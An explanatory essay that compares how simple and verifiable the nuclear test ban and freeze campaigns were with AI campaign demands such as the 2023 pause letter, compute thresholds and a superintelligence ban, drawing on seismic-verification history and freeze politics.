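# Simple, checkable demands: the nuclear test ban and freeze compared with what AI campaigns ask for

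## What makes a political demand simple and checkable?

From the 1950s to the 1980s, campaigns against nuclear weapons asked governments to stop doing particular things, above all testing bombs and building more of them. Campaigns about artificial intelligence are more recent. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called for a halt of at least six months in training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. Since then campaigners have also asked for limits on the computing power used to train a model, for licences, and for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. In any such campaign, ordinary voters have to understand the demand, and somebody has to be able to check whether the government or company it targets has complied.

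A demand is checkable if an outsider can tell whether it has been met by observing or counting something, without trusting the party it binds. The procedures for doing this are called verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes them as tools or processes that make one party more confident that another is keeping the rules, usually by catching violations.

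### Simple to say and simple to check

Simplicity and checkability are separate properties, though people often treat them as one. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, put the demand "Ban superintelligence" into a single sentence, which more than 134,000 people have signed. People can understand it without a technical education, but an inspector in a data centre would have no agreed test for whether the developer had broken the ban. The demand is outcome-defined, meaning that it forbids an ability a system turns out to have and leaves open which acts a developer must avoid.

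Suppose a rule said that no one may use more than 10^26 operations to train an AI model. Few voters could say what an operation is, or picture a 1 followed by 26 zeros, but an auditor with the right records could add up the total. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that outside parties, such as the firms that rent out computing power, could confirm the figure without seeing a developer's secrets. They concede that no standard method of measurement exists, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that companies do not necessarily disclose the exact figure or even track it. Still, these are disagreements about an amount, whereas people disagree about what the word "superintelligence" means.

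The demand for "no nuclear explosions in the atmosphere" comes close to the ideal of being both simple and checkable. Some demands are neither. In May 1983 the US House of Representatives passed a resolution for a nuclear freeze, a mutual US-Soviet halt to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Opponents had by then added many amendments, including a requirement that negotiators preserve the ability of the United States to "preserve freedom". That requirement was not simple, and no satellite could detect a breach of it.

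The original freeze proposal falls somewhere in between. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, a chapter from the mid-1980s, gives the proposal's simple, direct language as one reason popular support for it grew rapidly. It also notes that nobody had produced an authoritative, detailed statement of the proposal's provisions. For example, supporters had several different ideas for dealing with aircraft that could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs.

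How checkable a demand needs to be depends on how much cheating would matter. Supporters of the freeze thought ample warning of any significant secret programme was enough. Each side already had 20,000 to 30,000 warheads, so a few hidden ones would change little. The Reagan administration insisted on a higher standard and argued that even very intrusive inspection would give little confidence about warhead assembly. A little cheating might matter more with AI, since one hidden training run could produce a model that its owner can copy at will.

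### What there is to count in AI

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, is a very large collection of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes how developers arrive at those numbers. In pre-training, they feed the model enormous quantities of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge, but its answers are unpolished. In post-training, developers refine it by showing it worked examples, rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, also takes computing power. Newer "reasoning" models use much more of it because they work through a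 problem in intermediate steps before they answer.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation on numbers with a decimal point. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 such chips a year.

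Superintelligence has no unit of this kind. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good, quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

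That loop is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design or build better AI systems, which do the same in turn. *When AI builds itself*, published in 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes the end point as a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. "We are not there yet," the company wrote, though it was already delegating a growing share of its development work to AI. Sceptics suspect salesmanship, and Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who spoke of a "hype train". Salvaggio's question of what exactly the "self" is poses a more awkward problem for anyone drafting a rule. Engineers at AI companies already use AI to write code for the next model, so a ban would have to specify how much of this to allow.

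### Five questions to put to any demand

1. What object or act do observers count? A nuclear explosion is an event with a time and a place. "Irresponsible development" is an opinion about events.

2. Where does the line lie? Zero is the easiest line to police. Supporters of the freeze argued that a total halt would be simpler to verify than a quota, because any sign of new production would point to a violation and nobody would need to haggle over totals. A line above zero needs a unit and an agreed way of measuring.

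3. Whom does the demand bind? It may be two governments, every state that signs, or every company above a certain size. A rule that binds only the firms in one country leaves their foreign competitors free to carry on.

4. Who can observe a breach? Rivals can see some things from abroad. For others they need permission to enter. Scher and Thiergart judge that inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately, provided that someone lets them in.

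5. What ends the obligation? It could be a date, a condition or nothing at all. The *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963), which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, has no end date, but a state may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The 2025 statement on superintelligence would lift its ban after "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in", and each of those would need a test of its own.

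The table applies the questions to four demands.

| Demand | What observers count | Where the line lies | Whom it binds | Who can observe a breach | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No atmospheric nuclear tests (1963 treaty) | Nuclear explosions | Zero | States that join | Other states, from a distance | No end date; exit on three months' notice |
| Mutual nuclear freeze | Tests, warheads, missiles, some aircraft, bomb material | Present levels; like-for-like replacement allowed | The US and the Soviet Union | Each side's satellites for large items; inspectors for some others; in dispute for small and dual-use weapons | No fixed date; negotiated cuts to follow |
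| Six-month AI training pause (2023 letter) | Training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | GPT-4's power, with no unit | "All AI labs" | No named observer | Six months at the earliest |
| "Develop AI responsibly" | Nothing definite | Nowhere definite | Whoever accepts the phrase | Mainly the developer | Nothing |

The pause letter does better on some of these questions than on others. It has a duration, a reference point and a stated wish that the halt be "public and verifiable". But it sets the limit by a model's power, which nobody can measure directly. The Future of Life Institute's own *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different limit, because a small model with better training can outperform a larger one. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so outsiders could not have compared other models against it.

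"Develop AI responsibly" meets almost none of these criteria, and similar phrases appear in documents that are otherwise quite specific. The same 2023 letter called for safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Courts can apply words like "reasonable" every day because a judge has the authority to settle what they mean in each case, but nobody has that authority when the words are in a slogan.

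### The proxy problem

Observers can usually count only a proxy for the harm, so a party can comply with the letter of a demand about that proxy while the danger grows.

The preamble to the 1963 treaty names two aims, ending the contamination of the environment by radioactive substances and ending the arms race. Counting explosions made good sense for the first aim, because an explosion in the open air was very nearly the harm itself. For the second, explosions were only a proxy for the development of weapons. The treaty allowed underground tests unless their debris crossed a border, so a state could obey it in full and go on improving its warheads.

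Supporters of the comprehensive freeze argued that under a partial freeze, the arms race would continue or even speed up in whatever systems the agreement still allowed. A halt to making uranium and plutonium for bombs had a similar gap. In April 1983, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published a comment noting that both sides already had many tons of this material in storage. Either government could stop production, pass every inspection, and still add significantly to its arsenal from its stockpile.

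The best-known proxy for harm in AI is training compute. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model tends to be more dangerous, but neither link is tight. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, while granting that it is relatively easy to measure. Models with similar capabilities can require very different amounts of training compute. Heim and Koessler report that refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, although fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the cost. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a capability that would normally need 10^26 training operations needs only 10^24, because the model reasons longer or tries repeatedly when someone uses it. *Hardware-Level Governance of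 AI Compute* (2026) adds the example of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and gets comparable abilities with much less computation.

Recent evidence from inside a leading company suggests that tracking training compute can miss growing danger. METR, an independent organisation that studies AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, but anyone tracking only compute growth would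 have missed whatever acceleration there was. Outsiders would also struggle to check the better evidence, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative.

A proxy can also be too broad. A strict limit on compute would stop every model above it, including any that pose little risk.

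Heim and Koessler found that indicators closer to the harm, such as direct estimates of risk and tests of what a model can do, are better proxies than compute but much harder to measure, especially early on. But a developer can estimate compute before training starts. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for a global "pause button", settles for compute as a "pragmatic, albeit indirect" measure that allows governments to step in before a dangerous ability exists.

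Campaigners can try to close the gap by widening the count, as the freeze did when it covered testing, production and deployment together, or by letting regulators adjust the threshold as techniques improve. Both changes make the demand less simple. The wider count brought in aircraft that could carry both nuclear and conventional bombs, and a number that officials revise every year or two makes a poor slogan. Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* goes further, arguing that compute should not set the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead. A campaign for a hard cap on training compute therefore relies on compute thresholds more heavily than some of their leading academic defenders think is justified.

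## Was a nuclear test ban as easy to check as it was to ask for?

Governments argued for eight years about a ban on nuclear tests, mostly over how to check it. The treaty they signed in 1963 covered the tests they could already detect from a distance and left out those they could not agree on how to check.

### Fallout made each test a public event

In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. The history in the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* records that the bomb released almost twice the expected energy. Radioactive debris from the explosion, called fallout, reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. The crew fell ill and one man died. Later that year debris from a Soviet test fell over Japan.

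One ingredient of fallout, strontium-90, behaves like calcium in the body, so children who drank contaminated milk built it into their bones and teeth. From 1958, scientists and volunteers in St. Louis asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth. They collected about 300,000 and found that strontium-90 levels in the teeth had risen with testing. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) began campaigning against tests in 1957. In January 1958, the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for a test ban signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

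Pauling predicted that continued testing would cause more deaths from cancer. Edward Teller, a leading weapons physicist, answered that cigarettes would shorten lives far more. Whatever the health risk, each open-air test was a separate event that campaigners could protest.

In October 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, told President Eisenhower that a ban needed no inspectors, because other countries would record any nuclear explosion. Eisenhower replied that other countries would probably notice the largest explosions but could miss smaller ones within the vast Soviet landmass.

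Eisenhower's case grew stronger the next year. On 19 September 1957 the United States set off Rainier, the first underground nuclear explosion to trap all its radioactive products. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equal to the explosive energy of 1,700 tons of TNT. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, quote a former head of testing at the Livermore weapons laboratory, who said that concern about fallout had prompted the technique. In 1956 his team had waited up to three weeks for a safe wind. Public anxiety about tests had thus helped to move them underground, where outsiders would struggle to detect them.

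### How many listening posts?

In July and August 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban. They agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the air and the sea, where sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris would reveal an explosion. Deep underground tests were harder to identify because they would produce only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

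The experts accepted one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction, so distant instruments should all register an upward movement first. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so some should register a downward movement first. A network needed many stations to use this test on weak signals.

The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten on ships, which would identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining events, which Soviet experts estimated would number 20 a year and American experts 100. The delegates did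 not decide whether a suspicious event would trigger an inspection automatically or whether a government could veto it.

They had based their underground estimates on a single nuclear explosion, Rainier. In January 1959 American negotiators announced that data from tests in Nevada the previous October put the network's 90 per cent mark nearer 20 kilotons than five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s seismologists understood the true number to be approximately zero. Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated what a network could detect. In the early 1960s, too late for the negotiators, seismologists also found a much better way to tell earthquakes from explosions, when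 they noticed that earthquakes send far stronger waves along the earth's surface than explosions of similar size do.

Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the Air Force, raised a different doubt. He calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity would barely deform the surrounding rock, and that this "decoupling" could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A US government panel thought a factor of ten was more likely. The physicist Hans Bethe, who helped to present the idea in Geneva, recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole". They asked why a country that wanted an agreement was spending money on ways to evade one. Digging the hole turned out to be hard. The United States planned a $3.2 million cavity for an explosion of only 100 tons, and by 1965 it had spent more than that without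 starting the excavation.

Better science could narrow these disagreements, but it could not settle how high the chance of catching a cheat needed to be. Richards and Zavales regard that as a political judgement, and point out that governments kept asking technical panels to make it.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The three nuclear powers stopped testing in early November 1958, while their diplomats were still arguing. Nobody had built a control post, and the halt rested on public statements with varying conditions. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though he promised notice before any test. France, which had not promised to refrain from testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. That October it exploded the largest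 bomb in history, which Western observers estimated at 58 megatons, equivalent to 58 million tons of TNT.

The end of the moratorium was obvious without inspectors, but the preparations to resume testing had been much harder to see. A panel led by Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary work during the halt. The American government took the spirit of the halt more seriously. It had not let its laboratories buy cable for tests, in case the purchase looked like a plan to break the moratorium, so it was less ready when the halt ended.

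### Seven inspections or three

By 1960 the dispute had narrowed to a number that any newspaper reader could follow, the yearly quota of inspections on Soviet soil. The figures below come from Richards and Zavales and from Time's *Test Ban Chronology*.

| Date | What the US and Britain wanted | What the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than before, no figure named | None |
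| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

By 1962 better records had reduced the American estimate of unidentified Soviet events above magnitude 4.75 to between 10 and 15 a year. Seven inspections would have covered about half or more of these events, and three would have covered 20 to 30 per cent. Either quota would have created some risk of catching a cheat, so the gap looks small enough for a compromise.

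But politics also shaped how both governments treated the quota. Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies. President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, and Richards and Zavales doubt that he had the votes for a comprehensive ban even if Moscow had agreed to a quota. Opponents of a ban could reasonably point to uncertainty about earthquakes, but resolving that uncertainty might not have won them over.

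### What the 1963 treaty left out

Eisenhower had tried to get round the problem in April 1959 by offering a ban on "policeable tests" in the sea and the lower atmosphere. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected it because it would let the Americans keep testing underground and in space, and he rejected a similar Western draft in 1962. In July 1963 he changed his mind, and negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty within ten days. As the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin. The treaty has no verification clause, and each side would rely on its own instruments, which arms controllers call "national technical means".

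The treaty's drafters took care to keep the ban easy to check. They prohibited every nuclear explosion in the three environments, including peaceful ones for purposes such as excavation, because an outsider could not readily tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test. They also banned underground explosions whose debris crosses a border, to stop a government from covering a surface test with a little earth and calling it underground.

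Campaigners have a good claim to some of the credit. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against the bomb, attributes much of the pressure for a treaty to popular protest. *30 years later* (2026), from IPPNW, an international physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, does the same. Richards and Zavales add the shock of the Cuban missile crisis, a sharp rise in fallout during 1962, and a change in American strategy that made very large warheads less useful. Public pressure helps explain why governments wanted a ban, but the limits of detection and distrust over inspectors better explain why they settled for this one.

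The US Joint Chiefs of Staff also made their support for the treaty conditional on the country continuing an extensive programme of underground tests. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Fallout dropped greatly, and China conducted the last atmospheric test in 1980, but Richards and Zavales conclude that the treaty had little effect on weapons development.

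Public pressure declined as fallout did. Wittner writes that the movement shrank after 1963, as the treaty calmed people's fears and the Vietnam War drew activists away. A later accident suggests how much the protests had depended on people's fear of being exposed to radioactivity themselves. In February 1989, two underground tests in Soviet Kazakhstan leaked radioactive material into the air. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, report that 5,000 people came to a protest meeting at two days' notice. The last test at the site took place that October, and Kazakhstan closed the site in 1991.

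### The trouble with 150 kilotons

The next limit on testing capped the size of explosions, and the two governments spent years disputing how to measure it. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, forbade the United States and the Soviet Union to test weapons underground at more than 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. An American official had first recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. The figure rose to 150 because his defence secretary insisted. Van der Vink and Paine think the higher limit was chosen mainly because it would hardly disturb the American weapons programme. It took effect only in March 1976, which gave both sides almost two years to test bigger designs first.

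Seismic stations around the world could easily detect and identify an explosion of that size. To estimate its yield, analysts averaged the strength of the waves at many stations to get a magnitude, then converted the magnitude into kilotons with a formula they had derived from past tests of known yield. The American formula came mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep below the site absorbs part of the signal. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs much less, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal there.

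Richards and Zavales quote published formulas for both places, in which *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons:

- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
- Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

By the second formula, a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would register at about magnitude 6.08. An analyst who put that into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted that they had to correct for the geology, but to be cautious they recommended only about half the correction the data supported. On these formulas, half the correction would still make the same test look like more than 250 kilotons.

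Individual estimates of a test's size vary even with the right formula. In the 1970s American officials worked with a "factor of two", meaning that 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses later told Congress that a test they measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of appearing to be within the 150-kiloton limit, and an equal chance of appearing to be over 600. A government planning to cheat could not have counted on a low estimate.

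From 1981 to 1990, the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* supported the charge by pointing to a pattern of apparently excessive tests at one Soviet site. It also accused the Carter administration of adjusting the formula to avoid a confrontation. Van der Vink and Paine, who favoured a complete test ban, accused officials of exaggerating the uncertainty to delay one.

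The physical evidence supports them on the yields. In 1988 each country let the other measure one of its explosions on site. For the Soviet test, Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from seismic waves alone, very close to the on-site result. For the American test, the on-site method that Washington preferred gave 155 to 163 kilotons, which appeared to break the treaty's limit, while Soviet seismologists using distant stations got 140, which was within it. The two governments signed new verification rules in 1990 and ratified the treaty, 16 years after signing it.

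### A ban on explosions that does not define "explosion"

Even a complete ban leaves room for such disputes about size, because it depends on agreement about what counts as a nuclear explosion. The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", anywhere, but does not define a nuclear explosion. Weapons laboratories conduct experiments that come close to one. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, the negotiating parties all understood the ban to cover any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, however small. But an expert at Middlebury College told NPR (2026) that China and Russia may think the treaty permits small ones.

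The treaty does have a working global monitoring network, which the negotiators of 1958 lacked. The CTBTO (2026), which runs it, lists 307 of a planned 337 facilities as operating. They detect seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air and radioactive particles. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, a tenth of the five kilotons that the Geneva experts aimed for.

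In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret test below that level on 22 June 2020 and muffling it in a cavity, as Latter had described in 1959. China called the charge groundless. The CTBTO had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, but said it could not determine their cause from those data. Norwegian seismologists could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found that satellite images did not settle it either.

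Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, which estimated that decoupling in rock reduces a test's apparent yield 20- to 40-fold, so a test of several hundred tons could look like one of about ten tons. According to the study, tests below 100 tons would help mainly with safety and simple low-yield weapons, but those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a country improve its warhead designs.

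Inspectors could visit the site if the treaty were in force. That requires ratification by 44 specific countries, and thirty years after the treaty's adoption nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The dispute also threatens the part of the ban that outsiders can check. President Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. However, the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that his administration had taken no active steps to resume explosive tests by September 2026. *The CTBT at 30* also revives a 2023 proposal by Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, that the United States, Russia and China monitor one another's small underground experiments with radiation detectors. Each country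 would have to let the others in.

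## How did the nuclear freeze turn arms control into one sentence, and what did it win?

Randall Forsberg started as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. There she learned that the test-ban talks had deadlocked over whether to allow seven inspections or three, and she wondered why the two governments had not settled on five. By 1979 she was studying for a doctorate in arms control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and speaking to peace groups. Her proposal, a mutual freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, needed no quota.

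### The sentence and its small print

Arms control had become hard for outsiders to follow. *Nuclear Freeze* (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes the SALT II treaty of June 1979, which limited each side to 2,250 missile launchers and bombers, set lower limits for particular categories, and restricted technical improvements. The Senate stopped considering the treaty in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Forsberg wanted a goal with wide appeal. "It had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people," she said in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*.

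Forsberg's main change to peace groups' existing demands was to make the freeze bilateral. The historian Lawrence Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that several groups were promoting a halt to American production and deployment alone. In a December 1979 speech, Forsberg told them that if they asked the same of both the United States and the Soviet Union, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". She had earlier suggested pairing the freeze with a policy of non-intervention abroad, but dropped that demand before the speech.

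Her opponents had similar evidence about the public. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) cited two decades of surveys in which Americans rejected any nuclear agreement that would leave their country inferior or rely on the Soviet Union to police itself.

Forsberg's four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" came out in April 1980. The National Academies chapter on the freeze lists what she wanted to stop:

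- making uranium and plutonium for weapons
- testing nuclear weapons
- assembling warheads
- testing, producing and deploying missiles designed to carry them
- adding aircraft designed mainly for nuclear attack, or introducing new types

Under the freeze, governments could still repair their weapons and replace a worn-out missile with another of the same type. They could build new submarines to replace old ones if the new ones carried existing missiles. They would also need to keep some reactors running to make tritium, a form of hydrogen used in thermonuclear warheads, because half of it decays every 12 years. Negotiators would have needed many pages to write such details into a treaty, although the campaign could state its demand to voters in one sentence.

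A freeze at present levels also looks unfair to any government that thinks it is behind. In 1964 the United States proposed a partial freeze, and the Soviet Union refused because it would have been kept behind. In March 1982 President Reagan rejected Forsberg's freeze because he thought it would keep the United States behind. Her supporters replied that the two sides were roughly equal. Which side was ahead depended partly on what people counted. On the Heritage Foundation's figures, the Soviet Union led by 1.63 to 1 in missile launchers and bombers, while the United States led by 1.2 to 1 in warheads.

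### From 62 towns to 18 million voters

Forsberg and a colleague had planned to win over peace groups first, then other organisations and the wider public, and to enter electoral politics last. But enthusiasts in western Massachusetts dismayed the movement's leaders by putting the freeze on the ballot early, in November 1980. It won by 59 per cent to 41 across three state senate districts, in the same election that made Reagan president, and carried 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it.

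The campaign then spread quickly. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. On 12 June, during a United Nations session on disarmament, a crowd gathered in New York to demand a freeze and more spending on human needs. The Arms Control Association's *In Memoriam*, an obituary of Forsberg, puts the turnout at 700,000 or more, while The Nation's *Remembering June 12* (2007) puts it at about a million. Wittner puts it at nearly a million and calls it the largest political rally in American history up to that time. The campaign also collected more than 2.3 million signatures.

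That autumn, ten states voted on the freeze, and nine approved it. Counts of the local referendums vary, but the freeze won nearly all of those too. According to the Arms Control Association, 18 million Americans voted on it in November alone, and about 60 per cent said yes. Opinion polls showed even larger majorities.

These votes did not oblige anyone in Washington to act. Californians authorised their governor to write to the president and other federal officials. New Jersey's measure called for a "mutual, verifiable halt", with the savings going to human needs and tax cuts, and Michigan's called on Congress to move the money to civilian use. The Heritage Foundation argued that a yes-or-no ballot gave voters no way to record reservations, and that many had used it to express a general hope for fewer nuclear weapons. Some probably had, but the question specified which activities to stop,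 so it was a more definite instruction than a vote for peace.

### Could outsiders have checked it?

Earlier treaties limited launchers partly because satellites could count them. Lowenthal and Freedman warned that covering tests and production as well would require far more monitoring. The amount of extra monitoring depended on the item being restricted.

Missiles already in the field were the easiest to check, because silos stay where they are and deployment involves a lot of visible activity. Missiles on trucks are harder to count, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Verification of a Freeze* (1982), which sketched a model agreement, used the Reagan administration's own statements to make a good case that it could be done. Officials regularly published exact numbers for the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile, so it would have been odd for them to claim that they could not count it.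 They had even accused Moscow of breaking its own promised halt by finishing bases it had already begun.

However, counting launchers did not always reveal how many missiles there were. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-17 and SS-18, left their silos before their engines fired, so crews could reuse the silos. Hidden spare missiles might therefore have mattered, though experts disagreed about how long reloading would take.

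American instruments could also follow missile tests closely. Engineers needed 20 to 30 firings to prove a new design. Satellites detected the heat of each launch, listening posts near the Soviet border picked up signals, and radars in Alaska and at sea tracked the descending warheads. Tests of single components could escape notice, but Lowenthal and Freedman pointed out that these gave engineers less confidence that the whole weapon would work. To monitor nuclear explosions, President Carter's negotiators had agreed with the Soviet Union on unmanned seismic stations and, in principle, on-site inspections, but at least half the details were still unsettled.

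Production was harder to verify. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) cited American intelligence testimony that 49 Soviet plants made missile equipment. It argued that if the main assembly plants closed, satellites would soon detect any renewed activity. Lowenthal and Freedman were less confident, especially about missiles that were never moved from the factory to a launch site or were built near one. The plants that made uranium and plutonium for bombs were large, and American intelligence knew where they were. Even so, an expert on a panel whose discussion FAS published in April 1983 conceded that international safeguards could not prevent secret production of one or a few warheads. He thought, however, that they would detect cheating on any scale that mattered.

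Warheads were the hardest item. The federation's model would have shut the known warhead plants. The federation estimated that building secret replacements would take at least two or three years, which would give governments time to negotiate inspections of all nuclear facilities. It named three American plants and asserted that American intelligence had "no doubt" found the Soviet equivalents, which is a thin basis for this part of the agreement. Even this sympathetic draft of the freeze left out part of what the slogan promised. It allowed both sides to replace and upgrade aircraft and ships that could carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a complete halt did not seem politically feasible.

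The National Academies chapter gives both sides' arguments on verification without deciding between them. It reports that some analysts who had defended the SALT treaties as verifiable shared the administration's doubts about verifying a freeze on warheads and on small or dual-use weapons. These analysts' doubts deserve more weight than the administration's because they had no general objection to arms control. On this evidence, "verifiable" fairly described a freeze on launchers and missile flights. The claim was plausible for missile factories and bomb material if inspectors could visit, and doubtful for warheads.

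### How much cheating would matter

The Heritage Foundation called verification "highly difficult, if not impossible". A satellite could not show whether a missile in its silo carried one warhead or a dozen, or whether new software had made it more accurate. Heritage also asked why the freeze resolutions did not require on-site inspection, and suggested that their supporters expected Moscow to refuse. The complaint about inspection was reasonable for the ballot measures. California's, for example, called for a halt that both sides could check but did not name a method. But Forsberg, in her November 1982 *Scientific American* article, *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, proposed verifying compliance on the ground as well as by satellite.

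Supporters also argued that the United States could deter cheating without being sure of catching it. The Federation of American Scientists quoted Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, who said American officials had "low confidence" in their monitoring if the chance of detection was below 50 per cent. Yet Brown thought that even a chance slightly below 50 per cent would probably make cheating too risky for a Soviet planner. A government caught cheating would lose the treaty and face a renewed arms race.

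The federation also argued that a few hidden warheads would change little, because about 400 one-megaton bombs could devastate either country and each side could deliver the equivalent even after a surprise attack. But Heritage wanted enough American missiles to survive a first strike and then destroy Soviet forces as well as cities. By that standard, a Soviet advantage in numbers or accuracy could matter. The two sides disagreed about verification partly because they had different ideas of what nuclear weapons were for, which better satellites would not have resolved.

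### How Congress absorbed the freeze

Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution on 10 March 1982. Its wording was already softer than Forsberg's, since it asked the two governments to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze. Later that month, Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner offered a rival resolution for a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced levels", which Reagan endorsed. Under that plan, both countries could keep building weapons while they negotiated the reductions. Lowenthal and Freedman observed that the argument was now less about whether to freeze than about whether to do it before or after reductions.

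Their briefing and the National Academies chapter record the main votes.

| Date | Chamber | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 1982 | House | Replace an early freeze with reductions first and a freeze afterwards | Passed, 204–202 |
| 5 August 1982 | House | Approve the rewritten resolution | Passed, 273–125 |
| 4 May 1983 | House | Approve a heavily amended freeze resolution | Passed, 278–149 |
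| 31 October 1983 | Senate | Set aside Kennedy's freeze amendment | Passed, 58–40 |

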